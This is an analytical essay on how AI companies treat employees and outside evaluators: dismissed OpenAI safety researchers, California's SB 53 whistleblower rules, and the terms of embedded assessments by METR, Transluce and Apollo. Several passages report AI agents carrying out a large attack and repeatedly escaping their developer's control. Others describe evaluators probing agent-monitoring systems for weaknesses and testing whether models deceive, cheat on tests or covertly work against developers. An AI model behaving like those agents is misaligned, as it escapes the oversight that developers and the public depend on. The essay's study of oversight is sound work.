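A dismissal can silence other people even if the employer is telling the truth about it, because colleagues have to act on what they can see. Imagine an OpenAI engineer who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the company punishes people for working closely with outside evaluators. She would expect dismissals like these 30% of the time if it does, and 5% of the time if it doesn't, since some people really do break the rules. After the dismissals, she should put the chance at 40%:

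(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.40

She still thinks OpenAI is probably honest, but the risk now looks four times as large. She would bear most of that risk if she sent METR a frank message, while most of the benefit would go to the public, so she might reasonably decide to say less.

Uncertainty about the rule adds to the problem. If OpenAI had announced that it fired someone for copying model files to a personal laptop, other employees could avoid doing that and otherwise work as usual. Because it cited only "sensitive information", a cautious employee may also stop doing things that are allowed, such as asking an evaluator whether a test result looks strange. Some deterrence is legitimate, since companies need people to protect secrets, but it becomes harmful when people also stop having conversations the company wants them to have.

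Korbak and colleagues say that communications about their firing have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They probably know many of them well, but their report is second-hand and they are in a dispute with the company. The evidence about US military lawyers is somewhat better, because serving lawyers told the journalist Natasha Bertrand about their own fear.

To get good evidence of a chilling effect, OpenAI could count the safety concerns that employees raised before and after 1 October, the questions they sent to outside evaluators, and the objections they recorded ahead of launches. It could then compare teams that regularly work with outsiders to teams that rarely do. If people were afraid, these numbers should have fallen more in the first group.

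These counts could still be misleading. OpenAI might have tightened its rules on outside contact, which would reduce the number of messages even if nobody was afraid. Frightened staff might also move from ordinary conversation to an anonymous hotline, so a rise in formal reports could reflect fear. An anonymous survey would help, as long as an outside organisation ran it and OpenAI had asked the same questions before the firings.

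In July, before the dismissals, many OpenAI employees were evidently willing to disagree publicly with the industry's direction. The researchers say that 394 of them signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition that NPR describes as calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety could catch up. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that would suggest employees had become more afraid to speak out, although they might just disagree with the new wording. The petition is also only a rough measure, because signing alongside hundreds of colleagues takes less courage than being the one person who tells an evaluator about a problem.

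### California's lawsuit in November

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. The state blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

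The state brought the case under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it isn't a retaliation claim on behalf of the researchers. But its allegations about culture are close to their complaint, and the case could reveal internal documents about how OpenAI treated people who raised concerns.

California alleges in the lawsuit that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. If that is true, regulators may depend heavily on employees and outside evaluators to learn what happened, and they would learn less if employees stayed silent.

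### What SB 53 protects

A separate California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), applies to employees who raise concerns about the most advanced AI. It passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

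The law protects employees who report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. In either case, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe it. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

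The recipient matters as much as the content:

| Who receives the information | Does SB 53 list them? |
| --- | --- |
| California's attorney general | Yes |
| A federal authority | Yes |
| Someone with authority over the employee | Yes |
| Another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | Yes |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | No |
| Another AI company | No |
| A journalist | No |

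If OpenAI fired Korbak solely because of what he told METR, SB 53 might not protect him, even if everything he said was true and useful. The signers of the 2024 letter had asked for a way to raise concerns with an independent expert organisation, but the law does not include one.

The researchers might have a stronger claim based on what they told people inside OpenAI. Balesni discussed his work on monitorability with board members and senior executives, some of whom probably had authority over him. He would still have to show that he disclosed a danger covered by the law and that the disclosure contributed to his dismissal. Explaining why companies should agree on a common standard may not be enough.

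It is also uncertain whether all three count as covered employees. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation of a serious incident, so they plausibly qualify. Wang co-led the safety cases programme, but Forlini describes her as a programme manager, so a court might look closely at her responsibilities. California's older, general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it mainly protects those who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to people with authority inside the company.

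SB 53's rules on proof are more favorable to employees. An employee first has to show that a protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, though it doesn't have to be the main one. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

If the researchers had made protected disclosures and had also broken a rule, OpenAI would need more than proof of the violation, because it might normally give only a warning for the same violation. Its best evidence would be that it had fired other people for similar conduct who had no history of raising concerns.

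SB 53 would also have provided some of the protection Carmen Segarra lacked at the New York Fed, because it lets employees report a serious danger without identifying a regulation that was broken. But like the law she relied on, it might not protect a reviewer who only refused to change a finding.

### Company promises and a federal bill

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses.

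Some companies had made similar promises before the law passed. OpenAI published a policy in 2024 that forbids retaliation for concerns raised in good faith and offers an anonymous hotline. Anthropic promised in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy to let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy and to protect them from retaliation. It also said it would not use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

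An anonymous channel suits an employee who has found one serious problem and wants the board to know. It would not have helped Korbak much, because everyone involved in the investigation knew he was the one talking to METR. A promise not to punish people for raising concerns is also hard to apply to this dispute, since OpenAI says it kept that promise and fired the researchers for other reasons.

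A federal bill could protect more people. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees. They could complain to the Department of Labor and go to court if the department took too long. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. As introduced, the bill would protect reports to federal authorities, Congress and people inside the company who could investigate, so it would leave much the same gap as SB 53 for conversations with an outside evaluator.

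Companies could close much of this gap without a new law. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. For an investigation like METR's, the company could write down what its contact person may share and name someone to rule on unclear cases within a day. Before dismissing that contact person over information handling, it could give them the specific allegation in writing and have a board committee hear both sides. The committee could publish its conclusion without confidential details, so that colleagues would no longer have to guess what happened.

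## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to host embedded assessments, in which staff from outside organisations work in the companies' offices. Like resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, these evaluators work for a separate employer, so the AI company cannot fire them or write their performance ratings. But unlike a nuclear plant, which has to admit its inspectors, an AI company invites its evaluators, negotiates the terms and can decline to invite them back. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large AI developers to retain an independent auditor every year, though the developer still hires the auditor.

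### From a three-week pilot to public pledges

In March 2026, an employee of METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, spent three weeks looking for ways around part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. It found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The evaluator was there by invitation, since someone at Anthropic had started the collaboration, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

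In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR reported in October that one person from each organisation had also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

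These visits are good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses a company has missed. They are much weaker evidence about social and career pressure, because no evaluator stayed long and the companies wanted the help.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of evaluators who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

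Evaluators had previously accepted very different terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish their research, and the contract terms were confidential. A tester could therefore have trouble telling readers how the company had limited the work.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

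Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

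A month later, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation has a separate agreement, and Transluce and Apollo have published the most detail about theirs.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is embedded | Six METR staff | Six people from Apollo, plus staff from the other three |
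| How long | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Who pays | METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free model tokens; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace |
| Who approves individuals | Unclear | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
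| Redaction | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Use of employees' statements | Unclear | Apollo may publish them only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Cooling-off periods | Unclear | Part of OpenAI's protocols |
| Escalation | Unclear | Transluce can go to executives and then to a board committee |

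### How the Transluce pilot works

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch models that deceive people, manipulate them or cheat to get a good score. It set out the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Transluce proposes staff, and OpenAI approves them after screening for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The approved staff work at OpenAI for six weeks, starting in early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and documents about safety cases.

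Transluce's evaluators can ask OpenAI for anything else they need. OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly.

Transluce then writes a report and gives OpenAI an advance copy. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce has editorial control and can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The committee receives the full version.

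Suppose Transluce discovers that a test misses a certain kind of lie, but only when OpenAI runs it on the unreleased model. Transluce couldn't publish that result, though it could if the same flaw appeared in a released model. The committee would learn of the flaw and could demand a fix, but the public would have to rely on the committee. This restriction matters because the Hugging Face attack involved models that OpenAI was using internally.

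Transluce's escalation route is better than the one Carmen Segarra had at the New York Fed, because Transluce can reach people above the managers it is criticising, and those managers cannot fire its staff. But OpenAI's committee is still part of the organisation, and its usefulness depends on how willing it is to overrule executives.

### The need for another invitation

Refusing payment removes the simplest incentive to please the company. METR's policy is stricter than Transluce's terms for this pilot. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no AI company could bankrupt it by cancelling a contract.

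A company can still cut off an outside evaluator's access. METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared models and internal information, and each could leave the project silently before approving any of its information for publication. METR said these relationships influenced this exit option and smaller decisions. It had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

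Leaving out a weak claim can be good editing, so the better test is whether METR would also have left out an equally weak claim favorable to the company. METR stands by its conclusions, and few reviewers in any field have been so open about their compromises. Still, this is the clearest sign so far that depending on a company for access affects what an outside evaluator writes.

An evaluator can have an unselfish reason to soften a report. In an invented case, a blunt report raises the chance of losing next year's access from 10% to 30%, and that access would reveal five serious problems. The blunt version then costs one expected discovery:

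(0.30 − 0.10) × 5 = 1

If the softer wording loses less than that, the evaluator may sincerely think it is better for safety, much like the hospital ethicist who feared that a physician would stop calling.

Transluce will probably face this problem soon, because it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce's staff may be writing about OpenAI's limits on access while their employer negotiates to loosen them. Publishing the refused requests helps, because OpenAI would have to explain a pattern of refusals. It would help more if the two organizations agreed on minimum access for the second assessment before the first report came out.

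### Colleagues, friends and future employers

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, uses this disclosure to argue that METR is not independent. Gyges points out that an accountant who lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there.

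Gyges is right about authority. Social ties are harder to deal with because most of the people who know how to test these models come from the same small community. Excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company could leave an evaluator with few competent staff. A narrower rule could keep people with close ties to a company off the team that assesses it.

Daily contact can add to these ties, and evaluators who eat lunch with a monitoring team for months may come to trust its explanations too readily. Transluce's six-week stay leaves less time for attachment than Anthropic's ongoing arrangement, but evaluators on a short stay also learn less and need another invitation sooner. METR could rotate its team at Anthropic a few people at a time, though there is little evidence on rotating bank and nuclear inspectors.

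People also move between these organisations. Before joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Korbak and colleagues. Nothing suggests that either was lenient towards OpenAI before joining. An evaluator who would like to work there does have a reason not to annoy its staff, but bank examiners were, if anything, stricter in states where many of them later moved into finance.

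OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which Charnock and colleagues list among the ways to protect a company's secrets. A rule that stops an evaluator from joining a competitor protects secrets, but it doesn't reduce the evaluator's hope of a job at OpenAI. To reduce that hope, the rule would have to stop OpenAI from hiring the evaluator for long enough to make waiting unattractive.

An offer to buy an evaluator's whole organisation can also compromise its independence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like a contract to help OpenAI. The work may well make models safer, but it should count for less than an assessment by an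 evaluator with no prospect of being bought.

OpenAI's approval of individual evaluators is a more direct form of control. A security check is reasonable for anyone who will see unreleased models, and Transluce chooses whom to propose, so it has more say than the pollution regulator in Gujarat had when plants hired their own auditors. But "confidentiality" is a broad ground for rejection, and OpenAI could use it to reject an evaluator who has published harsh criticism. Transluce could reduce this risk by asking OpenAI for written reasons and publishing the number of rejections.

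### What employees can usefully tell an evaluator

Apollo will look for signs that OpenAI's models work covertly against their developers. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

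The rule has a sensible purpose. An engineer may misremember a test or know only part of the story, and a careless remark could end up in a public report. A formal attestation also makes the company answerable for a statement, which an informal conversation does not.

Its effect depends on what the employee says. "Look at the alerts from the second week of March" is very useful if Apollo can open those records, because Apollo can then rely on them instead of the employee's word. "My manager told us to skip that test" is much harder to use if the manager said it aloud, because OpenAI would have to confirm an embarrassing instruction that left no record. "People on my team are afraid to object" is harder still, because a company can hardly confirm a fear that its employees hide from it.

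How much this matters therefore depends on how many records Apollo can see. In a hypothetical case, employees tell Apollo ten important things, and OpenAI attests to half of the ones Apollo can't confirm itself.

| Invented figures | Wide access to records | Narrow access to records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Things employees say | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed by Apollo | 6 | 2 |
| Left for OpenAI to decide | 4 | 8 |
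| Attested by OpenAI | 2 | 4 |
| Published in total | 8 | 6 |

Narrow access reduces the number of findings Apollo can publish here by only two, but it doubles the number that depend on OpenAI's cooperation. If OpenAI attested only to the harmless findings, the total would understate the loss.

Asking for an attestation could also expose the employee. If three people knew about a cancelled test and Apollo asked OpenAI to confirm the cancellation, OpenAI would know that one of them probably talked. Apollo could hide its sources somewhat by asking for many attestations at once, including on matters nobody raised. Or a board committee could receive the employee's account and investigate it without telling the managers involved.

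NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This makes Apollo a poor second channel for an employee worried about their own manager. Such employees may be especially cautious after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, since SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures.

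OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. This should work well for technical questions, since an evaluator who needs to know why a monitor ignored an alert can ask for the engineer who built it. It will work badly for concerns that employees want to keep from the company, which are the most likely to go unreported elsewhere.

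### Redacted evidence

The first results from Anthropic's arrangement came out on 5 November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

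The same day, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on one point. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator trying only to please its host would probably not have published that disagreement.

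A lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report and was done under an older agreement that let the company veto publication. Anthropic nevertheless made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. More redactions in November don't necessarily mean more interference, because reviewers who see more confidential information have more to leave out.

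Redaction still weakens a protection against lenient evaluators. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that published evidence lets other scientists judge whether an evaluator did a good job and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring "overly-friendly evaluators". If readers see only a conclusion that risk is low, they can't tell a careful evaluator from a captured one. A second organisation could read the withheld evidence and publish only whether it agreed with the conclusion.

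### How the terms compare with proposed standards

On 18 September, before either company had announced its terms, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories asked for independent evaluators with full editorial control, several organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees.

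Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, make similar but more detailed recommendations. The two sets of recommendations are not entirely independent, because two of the people who wrote the paper also signed the letter.

| What the Forum or GovAI recommends | Closest term in OpenAI's pilots |
| --- | --- |
| Access equal to that of senior staff doing similar assessments (both) | Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's |
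| A specific reason for any refused request (GovAI) | OpenAI decides, and Transluce reports the refusals publicly |
| Continuous assessment with detailed reports at least quarterly (GovAI) | One report after six weeks from Transluce; two reports from a four-month pilot by Apollo |
| Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff (Forum) | Approved employees for Apollo, with limits on what it can publish |
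| Redaction limited in time and to a short list of interests (Forum) | Redaction of non-public information; no public results on internal-only models for Transluce |
| Unfiltered contact with the board (Forum) | Transluce can reach the board's safety committee |

OpenAI's terms are closest to the recommendations on escalation and openness about the terms themselves, and furthest from them on access and conversations with staff. Apollo's agreement does include one of GovAI's main safeguards, since OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But unfavourable findings will often rest on confidential information, so someone other than OpenAI should settle disputes about the real reason for a redaction request.

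Of the Forum's conditions, the one on retaliation addresses pressure most directly. It would protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits and give them funding they could count on after an unflattering report. METR gets some of that funding from outside donations. But neither money nor legal protection would oblige a company to let an evaluator back in, and losing access may be the most damaging penalty for these organisations.

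GovAI also wants the company to respond in public. A senior employee would be accountable for reviewing the findings, and the company would publish which recommendations it accepts and report its progress. This would make it less likely that the company ignores an evaluator's frank findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's September principles, which give companies time to fix problems before the findings are published. That is reasonable for a flaw an attacker could use, but without a deadline it could also delay an embarrassing report.

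### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The pilots don't provide the "employee-like access" that Altman promised, as Transluce itself says. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Evaluators miss a lot without those messages, because engineers often discuss strange results on Slack before anyone writes a formal report, and some results never get one.

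In late September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders needed access equivalent to an employee's. The next day, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such assessments might have little value if evaluators lacked access or resources. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted the narrower terms described in its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Accepting was probably better than refusing, because some access is better than none and Apollo insisted on being able to explain the limits on its access. But it shows that the AI company has the stronger bargaining position.

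Apollo has already used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from determining whether models can act against users. Nightingale researchers also thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract terms, readers might never have learned this.

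The companies have reason to be cautious. Anthropic says some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people working onsite are likely to come across secrets unrelated to their task. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the access covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

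Those reasons justify limits on what evaluators publish or take out of the building better than limits on what they may see. Evaluators who work on company devices, in company offices and under confidentiality agreements can read a lot without taking it anywhere. Unrestricted access to Slack would be hard to defend because internal messages contain private matters such as illness and pay. OpenAI could still give evaluators access to the channels where staff discuss training, monitoring and incidents.

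Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible evaluators, and thinks the pilots may satisfy a separate commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He still considers them a retreat from Altman's pledge. His judgment seems fair for now, but the pilots will look more like a cautious beginning if the assessment planned with Transluce for 2027 brings much wider access.

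### Evidence on how evaluators behave

Nobody has yet measured whether working inside an AI company makes evaluators more lenient, because the arrangements are too new. Transluce's staff, for example, were due to start only in early December. METR's account of its compromises suggests that the pressure exists. Evaluators can still criticise a host in public, as METR did when it disagreed with Anthropic and Apollo did when it complained about OpenAI. But these cases don't show how many criticisms were left out of the reports.

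The companies could measure this while the programmes are small. Every few months, an evaluator's embedded team and an equally skilled group that has never worked at the company could independently judge the same evidence. If the embedded team became steadily more favourable than the outsiders, its judgement might be shifting, or it might have learned something about the company that the outsiders didn't know. Later incidents would help distinguish these explanations if both groups had written down in advance what they expected to go wrong.
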